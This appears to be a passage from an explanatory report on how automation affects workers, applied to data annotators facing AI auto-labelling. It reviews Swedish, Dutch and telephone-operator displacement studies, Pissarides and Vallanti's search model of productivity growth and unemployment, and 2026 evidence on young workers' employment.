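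Over 28 years, even a small percentage loss added up to an estimated one to 2.2 times a worker's initial annual earnings. People who were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost more, about 8% to 11% of what similar people earned, and spent 1.2 to 1.4 fewer years in work.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the lowest earners lose most because finding a new job takes time, and people with low earnings in one occupation also tend to take longer to find work in another. If changing jobs were easy, the best typists would have the most to lose, since few of them would be equally good at something else, while a poor typist could do just as well as a cashier. Unemployment data support this explanation, as workers in the lowest-paid third of declining occupations spent 63 more days registered as unemployed, about 20% more than usual for that group.

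However, registered unemployment and state retraining together accounted for only 22% of the working time that this group lost. The rest may have gone on job searches without benefits, private training or time outside the labour force. Unemployment figures can therefore leave out most of the working time that displaced people lose.

The average worker in a declining occupation probably ended up earning more in 2013 than in 1985, even after inflation. Swedish median wages grew by about 1.8% a year in real terms, or roughly 65% over those 28 years, so someone who fell 5% behind could still earn far more than before. But these workers did not catch up with similar people in other occupations, and the lowest earners fell furthest behind.

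Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, so losses might be larger elsewhere. In earlier work on the United States, the same researchers found similarly modest average losses, though the estimates were less precise. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) identified labour-saving technology by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, and found that exposure to it reduced American workers' earnings.

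### Why total employment can stay stable

Feigenbaum and Gross also studied young women who reached working age after their city had switched to dial telephones. These women had lost a major source of first jobs. Exchanges had hired constantly because up to 40% of operators left each year. Perhaps one in seven white women born in the US around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

Still, the switch had almost no measurable effect on the share of young women in work. The best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −0.8 to +0.9. The lost operator jobs had employed only 0.66% of young women, so this estimate alone can't rule out that none of those jobs were replaced. But the researchers also found no fall in employment in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35, which makes the result more convincing.

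Entrants mostly went into other service jobs. Among young working women, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Secretarial jobs paid about as much as operator jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less. On average, working women aged 16 to 20 were in occupations that paid about 2% less than those they would have been in without automation.

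Stable total employment can hide the losses of incumbents, the people already in the job. Suppose 1,000 women in a city have jobs, 20 of them at the telephone exchange. The exchange switches to dial and all 20 lose their jobs, while local offices hire 20 more typists. Five of the new typists are former operators, and 15 are school-leavers who would otherwise have joined the exchange. The number of women with jobs is still 1,000, but 15 former operators are out of work.

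Entrants can adapt more easily than incumbents because they haven't yet spent years learning the old job. A 17-year-old who hears that the telephone exchange is closing can learn to type instead, whereas a 35-year-old supervisor has skills that only telephone companies need. The harm to incumbents is hard to see in aggregate figures because they become a smaller share of the workforce each year, as school-leavers who never held the old job join it.

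Most of the extra secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. For example, a doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire someone to take notes. Feigenbaum and Gross see this as a case of the reinstatement effect, in which employers find new uses for labour that automation has made available. Cheaper telephone calls don't seem to have created the new jobs, since companies usually raised their prices when they introduced dial service, which saved businesses very little time.

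Displaced workers' prospects seem to depend heavily on the state of the economy when they lose their jobs. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after the switch to dial. The Swedish losses were also larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

### How many other jobs a worker can reach

A growing economy doesn't help displaced workers much if they can't get the new jobs. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs, and the occupations they could move into have ten vacancies a month. If they fill every vacancy, the average wait is five and a half months. With 50 vacancies a month, it is one and a half months. If there are ten vacancies a month but automation also displaces 100 people from a second occupation who can do the same work, the average wait for all 200 is ten and a half months.

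del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, simulated this process for 464 American occupations. They used real job changes between 2010 and 2017 to estimate how often people move from each occupation to each of the others. In each round of the simulation, every unemployed worker applies for one vacancy, usually in an occupation that people with the same background often enter. Each employer then picks one of its applicants at random. A worker's chances therefore depend both on the number of vacancies within reach and on how many other people can reach them.

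The researchers then simulated automation, using published estimates of how easily computers could do each occupation's work. They cut jobs in the more vulnerable occupations and added the same number elsewhere. Unemployment still rose substantially for about a decade, because the people who needed work couldn't get many of the new jobs. The limits on movement between occupations made unemployment about 25% higher than it would have been if anyone could take any job, for example 5% instead of 4%.

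Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had an estimated 72% chance of computerisation, but in the simulation, long-term unemployment (over 27 weeks) rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. An estimate of how well models can label images is therefore not enough to predict how long annotators will be out of work.

The sizes of these effects depend on the model's assumptions, some of which are optimistic. The model assumes people can move anywhere in the country for a job, though many can't. It also leaves out wages, so it can't show how many people find work quickly by accepting lower pay.

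### Would annotators lose more or less?

None of these studies followed annotators. How well the results apply to annotators depends on which features of their situation matter most.

Short tenure is the best reason to expect smaller losses among annotators. Longer-serving Dutch workers and older telephone operators lost more, while most respondents in the Egyptian survey had been on their platform for less than seven months. Someone who has drawn bounding boxes for half a year hasn't built a career around it and may have another job. This reasoning doesn't apply to long-serving annotators such as Krista Pawloski.

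General skills may help too, since many annotators have degrees, speak several languages and are used to learning new instructions quickly. Bessen, who developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s, recalls in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* that many typesetters learned to use computers and became desktop publishers. But many people turned to annotation because their degrees and languages hadn't got them better work.

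Low earnings, however, suggest larger losses for many annotators, who earn little even by local standards. Edin and colleagues found large losses among the lowest earners, both in the Swedish workforce as a whole and within each occupation. The Swedish pattern seems to come from the difficulty of finding another job, so it could be stronger in Cairo or Caracas, where less help is available.

Weak local demand for workers could make the losses much larger. The telephone operators' successors did well partly because offices were hiring, but they did badly where the Depression was worst. An annotator in a city with few formal jobs may face similarly weak demand permanently.

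The lack of unemployment insurance has a fairly small effect on the average loss. Dutch workers could usually claim benefits for up to 38 months, but benefits replaced only about 15% of the earnings they lost. Without benefits, the average Dutch worker's net loss over five years would have been about €4,000 instead of €3,400. For someone who is out of work, though, benefits can pay the rent during a search for a decent job. Without them, an annotator may have to take the first job available, which shortens unemployment but could lower earnings for years.

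The biggest difference is probably that requesters can all automate at about the same time, since they can start using the same new model within weeks. When a Dutch firm automated, many of its competitors had not yet automated, so a worker who left could apply to them for similar work. Other freelance work that annotators might turn to also seems to be shrinking. Annotators may therefore have fewer vacancies within reach and more people competing for each one.

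The speed of the change matters for the same reason. Dutch and Swedish workers generally lost less than people in studies of mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues think this is because occupations usually decline slowly, which gives workers time to find another job before they lose the old one. They warn that rapid progress in machine learning could make future declines faster and more costly.

This evidence suggests small losses for people who annotate for a few months alongside another job. Full-time annotators with few local alternatives could easily lose a larger share of their income than the average Dutch or Swedish worker did. The studies can't show how many annotators are in each group or provide a reliable estimate of either loss.

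Even if researchers started following annotators' earnings now, they would need years to learn whether those earnings recover after people lose work. A study of annotators who lost work in 2026 would have to run until 2030 to cover as many years as the Dutch study, and until the 2050s to match the Swedish one.

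## Long-run unemployment data: what Pissarides and others measured

Automation can leave individual workers worse off for decades without raising unemployment for long, so the reassuring argument's claim about the unemployment rate has to be tested separately. Using data from 15 industrial countries, Pissarides and Vallanti (2004) found in *Productivity Growth and Employment* that faster productivity growth reduced employment in the first year but raised it afterwards. This is good evidence that total employment recovers, but their explanation holds only if existing jobs can adopt nearly all new technology, and many annotation jobs can't.

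### The search model

Christopher Pissarides won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2010 for his work on why unemployed people and vacant jobs exist at the same time. In the search model that he helped develop, jobseekers and employers need time to find each other. Unemployment settles where the number of people finding work each month equals the number who start looking for it. If no jobs become obsolete, the unemployment rate is

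$$u = \frac{n+s}{f+n+s}$$

where $s$ is the rate at which jobs end, $n$ is the rate at which people from outside the labour force start looking for work, and $f$ is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs.

For the United States, Pissarides and Vallanti set $s$ and $n$ at about 0.1 a year each. If the average search takes 3.8 months, $f$ is about 3.2 and unemployment is 6%. If firms recruit less and the average search lengthens to five months, unemployment rises to 7.7%, even though jobs end no more often.

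Recruiting costs money now, while the profit from a new worker arrives over several years. Firms therefore keep adding vacancies until the expected cost of filling one equals the value of the job. Faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress, can raise or lower that value.

Faster productivity growth raises the value of a job if the job's profits grow along with productivity, which economists call the capitalisation effect. A job that earns a profit of $\pi$ in its first year is worth $\pi/(r+s-a)$, where $r$ is the interest rate, $s$ is the chance each year that the job ends, and $a$ is the growth rate. If the first-year profit is $100, the interest rate is 4% and the chance of the job ending is 10% a year, raising growth from 0.8% to 1.9% increases the job's value from $758 to $826, so firms will spend more on filling it.

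Growth can also make jobs obsolete, an effect called creative destruction. Suppose a worker in a new job produces $110 a day after the cost of equipment, and would leave for anything better than $100. If the job can't use new technology, the worker keeps producing $110 while rising productivity elsewhere leads other employers to offer more. The job ends once the worker could get more than $110 elsewhere. This takes about five years at 2% growth and less than two and a half at 4%, so faster growth destroys jobs sooner and makes firms less willing to create them.

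Which effect wins depends on $\lambda$ (lambda), the share of new technology that existing jobs can adopt. The life of a job before it becomes obsolete is

$$T = \frac{\ln(p/z)}{(1-\lambda)a}$$

where $p$ is what the worker produces at the start and $z$ is the lowest pay the worker would initially accept. With the same numbers and 2% growth, the job lasts about five years if $\lambda$ is 0 and about ten if it is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 1, it never becomes obsolete.

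A technology can require new equipment and still count towards $\lambda$. Pissarides and Vallanti give the example of a new version of Microsoft Windows that needs a more powerful computer. The worker keeps the same job and learns the new version. An annotator who used to draw boxes by hand and now corrects a model's boxes has likewise adopted the technology in the same job. If the requester stops buying boxes and hires lawyers to grade chatbot answers, the technology has created jobs, but the annotator couldn't adopt it in the old job.

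### What happened when productivity growth changed

Pissarides and Vallanti used annual data from 1965 onwards for the United States, Japan, Norway and twelve members of the European Union, 462 observations in total. They left out Greece because some data were missing, and Spain because its rapid rise in unemployment and the introduction of temporary contracts in 1984 made it an outlier for reasons unrelated to productivity.

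They measured TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and employment by 1%, and capital receives a third of income. Capital and labour then account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth, leaving 1.3. The researchers express this remainder as the improvement in labour efficiency that would have had the same effect, which is 2% here.

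They then estimated equations for employment, wages and investment together, because each affects the others. One extra percentage point of TFP growth lowers employment by about 0.05% in the first year if wages and capital don't change. That would be roughly 90,000 jobs in the United States today. By the second year, employment is slightly higher than it would have been without the faster growth. Pissarides and Vallanti think employment falls at first because firms can close jobs faster than they can create them.

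Measured productivity often rises in a boom because firms use their staff and machines more intensively, which could create a false link between productivity and employment. To check for this, the researchers added several measures of the business cycle, and the estimated effect of TFP barely changed. They also got similar results for the countries where they could correct for changes in working hours.

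The equations include a separate term for each year, which removes anything that affected all 15 countries equally. The estimates therefore come from comparing countries whose productivity was growing at different speeds. If AI affected employment in every country equally and at the same time, this method wouldn't detect the effect.

The researchers used their equations to simulate the slowdown that began in the 1970s. American TFP growth fell from an average of 1.90% a year in 1960–73 to 0.80% in 1974–92. With everything else held constant, predicted unemployment rises from 4.96% to 6.60%, close to the actual average of 6.82%. Half of the predicted rise occurs within five to six years. In Europe, TFP growth fell from 3.95% to 1.79%, and predicted unemployment rises from 2.26% to 5.10%, against an actual average of 6.60%.

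A second simulation used the actual changes in productivity growth in each period. The table shows how far average unemployment was above its 1970–73 level, in percentage points:

| Period | US, actual rise | US, predicted rise | Europe, actual rise | Europe, predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | 1.44 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| 1980–89 | 2.21 | 1.91 | 5.27 | 2.49 |
| 1990–97 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 6.33 | 2.45 |

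The equations match the United States data closely, but the researchers fitted them to data from the same years, so this is a weaker test than a forecast. In Europe, productivity explains only about 40% of the rise in unemployment by the 1990s.

In these countries, unemployment was higher when productivity growth was slow, which contradicts the fear that faster technical progress means fewer jobs. If AI speeds up growth and the old relationship holds, any resulting rise in national unemployment should be small and brief.

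### How much the model explains

In Pissarides and Vallanti's model, faster growth raises job creation only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.96, which means that nearly all new technology must be usable in existing jobs. At that value, a job would last up to 67.5 years before becoming obsolete. Since the average job ends for other reasons after ten years, almost none would last that long.

The threshold has to be high because the capitalisation effect is weak. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, its most favourable value, and reduced American growth from 1.9% to 0.8%. Unemployment in the model rose only from 4.96% to 4.98%, whereas their equations had predicted a rise to 6.60%. When growth slows in the model, firms recruit less, but wages then fall enough to restore most of the lost profit.

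They got a larger effect by assuming that wages follow productivity but don't respond to how hard it is to find workers. They report that unemployment then rises to 5.68%, which accounts for a little under half of the estimated increase. However, with the stated interest rate and job length, the formula in the 2004 paper gives about 5.4%, or roughly a quarter of the increase. The published version, *The impact of TFP growth on steady-state unemployment* (2007), likewise concludes that capitalisation explains only part of the effect.

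The unexplained part makes the estimate of $\lambda$ less certain. The threshold of 0.96 assumes that growth creates jobs only through capitalisation. If growth also creates jobs in another way, that effect could outweigh more creative destruction, and $\lambda$ could be well below 0.96. The finding that growth has gone with lower unemployment is therefore more secure than the conclusion that almost all new technology went into existing jobs.

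One candidate for the missing force is that workers are slow to adjust their expectations about pay. Suppose workers are used to wage rises of 2% a year and productivity growth falls to 1%. If they keep demanding 2%, labour becomes too expensive and firms hire fewer people until expectations adjust. When growth speeds up, the same delay makes labour cheap for a while. Pissarides and Vallanti note that such effects are temporary but can last many years. If these effects explain most of the relationship, the jobs gained from faster growth would eventually disappear.

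### Evidence from other periods and theories

Theory alone doesn't predict whether unemployment will rise or fall. In *Growth and Unemployment*, Aghion and Howitt (1994) assumed that workers have to change jobs before firms can use a new technology. In their model, the effect on unemployment depends on the source of growth, such as larger innovations, more frequent innovations or learning on the job. This matters for AI because a model that helps annotators make fewer mistakes and a model that replaces them could add the same amount to national productivity, but only the second forces annotators to look for other work.

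Hatton's data for Britain cover a much longer period, from 1871 to 1999. *Can Productivity Growth Explain the NAIRU?* (Hatton, 2007) examines the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. Faster productivity growth lowered this rate, but explained only part of the large changes in average unemployment between decades. An earlier version, *Can Productivity Growth Explain NAIRU?* (Hatton, 2002), reported that institutional changes seemed to have strengthened the effect of productivity, particularly after the Second World War. A country with different labour-market institutions may therefore get fewer jobs from the same productivity growth.

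Those changes in average unemployment could last for much of a working life. *Unemployment and the UK labour market* (Hatton and Boyer, 2005) reports that British unemployment averaged 2% in the 1950s and 1960s, far lower than ever before or since. Even if unemployment shows no upward trend over more than a century, that is little help to someone who loses a job at the start of two decades of high unemployment.

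Uneven productivity growth seems to matter as well as slow growth. In *Unemployment and Productivity in the Long Run*, Benigno, Ricci and Surico (2010) found that American unemployment since the 1960s tended to be high when productivity growth was slow or volatile. Slow growth alone explained unemployment poorly in the late 1980s and late 2000s. Including volatility helped, because it fell sharply as unemployment declined in the 1980s.

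Benigno and colleagues attribute this to wages rising more easily than they fall. If productivity growth alternates between 1% and 3% a year, it averages 2% and wages never have to fall. Growth that alternates between 5% and −1% has the same average, but wages should then fall every other year, and employers cut jobs if workers won't accept lower pay. AI-driven growth with frequent setbacks could therefore raise unemployment even if average growth rose.

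Requesters set crowdworkers' pay, so some of the damage that appears as unemployment among ordinary employees would appear as lower pay for crowdworkers.

Wage cuts can also help restore total employment. In *The phantom of technological unemployment*, Kapeliushnikov reviews this and other ways economies have made up for jobs lost to machines, such as lower prices and higher investment. He concludes that total labour demand has never fallen permanently, and that technical progress has had a positive or neutral effect on employment across whole economies.

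His review predates ChatGPT, and its forecast that technology wouldn't change fast enough to cause a surge in unemployment may not apply to AI. The historical record is still strong evidence against permanent mass unemployment. But if displaced annotators end up in lower-paid work, their earnings stay down even after the unemployment rate recovers.

In a 2026 lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind distinguished two kinds of technological unemployment: structural, when there aren't enough jobs for everyone, and frictional, when jobs exist but displaced people can't get them. Annotation employs too few people to cause structural unemployment by itself. Frictional unemployment is much more plausible for annotators, and it can last for the rest of someone's career even in an economy that creates plenty of jobs.

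### Pissarides on AI and slow growth

Pissarides is optimistic about jobs but pessimistic about growth. In a March 2026 lecture reported in Peking University's *AI Won't Take Your Job* (2026), he said that most jobs would change rather than disappear, and that "if we do it properly, there isn't going to be any mass unemployment". He identified three obstacles to adjustment: people don't know where the new opportunities will be, AI work is concentrated in a few cities, and many workers lack the right skills. An annotator in a small town in Kenya could face all three.

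He used bank tellers as an example of successful adjustment, saying that they lost the task of handling cash but relationship managers emerged in their place. This is true of some work in banks, but American teller jobs have fallen by more than 40% since 2007. The lecture report doesn't give the number of tellers who became relationship managers, which is what matters for judging whether individual tellers recovered.

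In a June 2026 essay for the Chinese financial news site Yicai, Pissarides argued that people create jobs using whatever technology is available, and that human imagination won't run out. His example was the professional dog walkers who now work in a park near his London home, where twenty years ago owners usually walked their own dogs at weekends. Such jobs can pay well, but they depend on busy, well-paid neighbours. A former crowdworker in Cairo may find far fewer customers than an equally imaginative one in London.

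The essay also describes a problem for young professionals. Junior lawyers and paralegals used to spend hours searching through old cases, but a chatbot can now do this in five minutes, so senior lawyers have started using AI themselves and hiring fewer juniors. Pissarides suggests that some young people will become engineers instead, which could make the economy more productive. People who have already trained as lawyers, however, could end up competing for the expert annotation work that displaced crowdworkers might hope to get.

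Pissarides told Bloomberg in July that he saw little sign of a productivity boost from AI and doubted that it would match the computer boom of the 1980s and 1990s. The Star's *AI won’t bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner* quotes him telling a conference that "the days of fast productivity growth are over, whatever we do". One reason is that up to 40% of British and American jobs won't be affected by AI. If productivity in those jobs doesn't improve, growth in the other 60% must rise by 1.7 percentage points to raise the average by one point, assuming that output per job is similar.

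The forecast is uncertain. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI may rescue economic growth but expects this to take time. Pissarides also said, in a lecture reported in Politis' *AI is changing work but not as we fear*, that large gains usually come only after companies reorganise their work around a new technology.

But if growth stays slow, Pissarides's research is much less reassuring about AI. He and Vallanti found that unemployment falls when productivity growth *rises*. Without a rise, there is no extra capitalisation effect to create jobs for displaced workers. Slow growth doesn't imply mass unemployment either, since the model also has a stable unemployment rate at low growth. His optimism about AI must therefore rest mainly on people's ability to invent new jobs and on good policy, neither of which the 2004 study measured.

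Slow national growth could be the worst outcome for annotators. Auto-labelling could eliminate most of their work while adding too little to national productivity to show up in the figures, so they would lose their jobs without the stronger labour market that has usually come with faster growth.

Pissarides also expects AI's slow adoption to give workers time to adjust. In the Yicai essay, he points out that steam engines took about 50 years to come into wide use, and he compares AI's slow spread to the search for jobs. Companies wait because they don't yet know which uses will be worthwhile or what governments will allow. AI developers have much less reason to wait before using their own models to label data, so annotators may get less time to adjust than other workers.

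### Why the estimates can't settle the annotators' case

Pissarides and Vallanti's data cover only rich countries, most of which have strong formal labour markets and unemployment benefits. They don't cover Kenya, Egypt, the Philippines or Venezuela, where many annotators live. The higher growth that AI might bring could also occur mainly in the countries that own the models.

Their estimates are also national averages. Pissarides and Vallanti say that individual sectors with fast technological change may still see substantial creative destruction, and their finding is compatible with a lot of it. As a rough illustration, if 4% of jobs could adopt none of the new technology and the rest could adopt all of it, the average $\lambda$ would still be 0.96. In the United States, that 4% would be more than six million jobs, about thirty times the number of people who earned anything from annotation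 in 2024.

Fast progress in one sector makes the condition harder to meet. The minimum $\lambda$ for faster growth to help rises to 0.972 with 5% annual growth instead of 2%, and to 0.988 with 8%. At 8%, jobs become obsolete after at most 11.5 years. The cost of automated labelling could easily change faster than 8% a year, so even a small share of technology that annotators' jobs can't adopt might reduce job creation.

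A platform that shuts down is near the extreme case of $\lambda = 0$. When Amazon shut down Mechanical Turk, the workers couldn't adopt a better technology in the same job, because the job no longer existed. The workers at Covalen were in a similar position if Meta no longer needed their prompts. An outsourcing firm that teaches its staff to check a model's labels has a higher $\lambda$, at least until the model no longer needs checking. Two annotators who label the same kind of image can therefore have very different prospects, depending on whether anyone has a reason to retrain them.

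The study also concerns permanent changes in the *rate* of growth. In its model, the level of technology has no effect on long-run unemployment, so a single improvement that eliminated all routine labelling would leave that rate unchanged, regardless of what happened to the annotators.

The model also doesn't test whether displaced people recover. It assumes that workers have the same abilities and that every unemployed person has the same chance of finding a job. In the model, new jobs use the latest technology and pay more than obsolete ones, so a displaced worker eventually gets a raise. In the Dutch and Swedish records, however, people affected by automation or occupational decline earned less than similar workers for years. Citing Pissarides and Vallanti as evidence that annotators will regain their earnings therefore means relying on an assumption of the model.

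### What the unemployment rate leaves out

Most countries follow definitions from the International Labour Organization, which divide adults into three groups. Employed people did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week or were temporarily away from a job. Unemployed people had no work, were available for it and had recently looked for it, usually within the past four weeks. Everyone else is outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the employed and unemployed combined.

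Under these rules, the same loss of work can affect the unemployment rate very differently. Suppose ten crowdworkers each work 30 hours a week, and models then take 90% of that work, or 270 hours a week. If the remaining 30 hours are spread evenly, each worker has three hours a week and all ten count as employed. If one worker keeps all 30 hours and the other nine look for jobs, those nine count as unemployed. Crowdwork platforms tend to spread the loss, so the official rate is an especially poor measure of it.

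The unemployment rate also excludes people who give up looking for work. Suppose 20 annotators lose all their work in a labour force of 1,000 that already has 50 unemployed people. If they look for jobs, unemployment rises from 5% to 7%. If they stop looking, for example because they can work only from home and can't find anything else suitable, it rises only to 5.1%, even though they have lost the same income.

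The broadest American measure of underemployment includes part-time workers who want full-time work, and people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past month. It would include a crowdworker who used to work full-time, now gets two hours a week and wants more. It wouldn't include someone with a full-time job who has lost the platform income that paid the rent, or an annotator who works the same hours for half the pay.

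In poorer countries, a low unemployment rate can mean that few people can afford to be unemployed. Someone without savings or benefits may start selling fruit the day after losing annotation work. That person never counts as unemployed, even if selling fruit pays much less.

Pissarides and Vallanti's main employment measure has a similar limitation, since it counts people rather than hours. Pissarides notes that the typical British working week has fallen from about 53 hours in the early twentieth century to 28 today. He sees this mainly as a benefit, because people with higher incomes can choose more leisure. But for a crowdworker who needs the money, losing hours is a pay cut, and a count of people with jobs doesn't separate that loss from chosen leisure.

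### Employment and AI in 2026

The latest American data show no general rise in unemployment caused by AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026, and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

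Like the estimates for freelance markets, the 19% is a relative loss, so it could include growth that young workers in exposed jobs missed. The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

AI may not be the only cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates when the original findings came out, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates can lead companies to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which would hurt young people most. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022, so it couldn't have caused any decline that started earlier.

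Young people in France may be facing a similar problem. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but concludes that it is too early to know AI's total effect on employment.

The first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, according to DG Trésor, but some companies used AI as a cover for other reasons. None of the employers behind the annotation layoffs described earlier named auto-labelling as the cause. Company explanations can therefore exaggerate the effect of AI in one industry and hide it in another.

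Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies with at least 20 employees, carried out between February and April. Two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. This fits Pissarides's view that AI's effect on national growth has so far been small.

The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment. Genre and Parpais add that the firms didn't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If prices don't fall, customers have little reason to buy more, so one of the main ways automation creates jobs may be weak. Higher profits could still create jobs through investment, though probably in different places and occupations.

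The pattern among young Americans differs from what happened to telephone operators, where the women already in the job suffered most and those entering the workforce found other work. Companies now seem to be protecting experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Crowdworkers of any age are more like the beginners, because requesters decide with each batch of tasks whether to buy their labour again. They would also be largely missing from the ADP data, since payroll records mainly cover employees and most crowdworkers are independent contractors.
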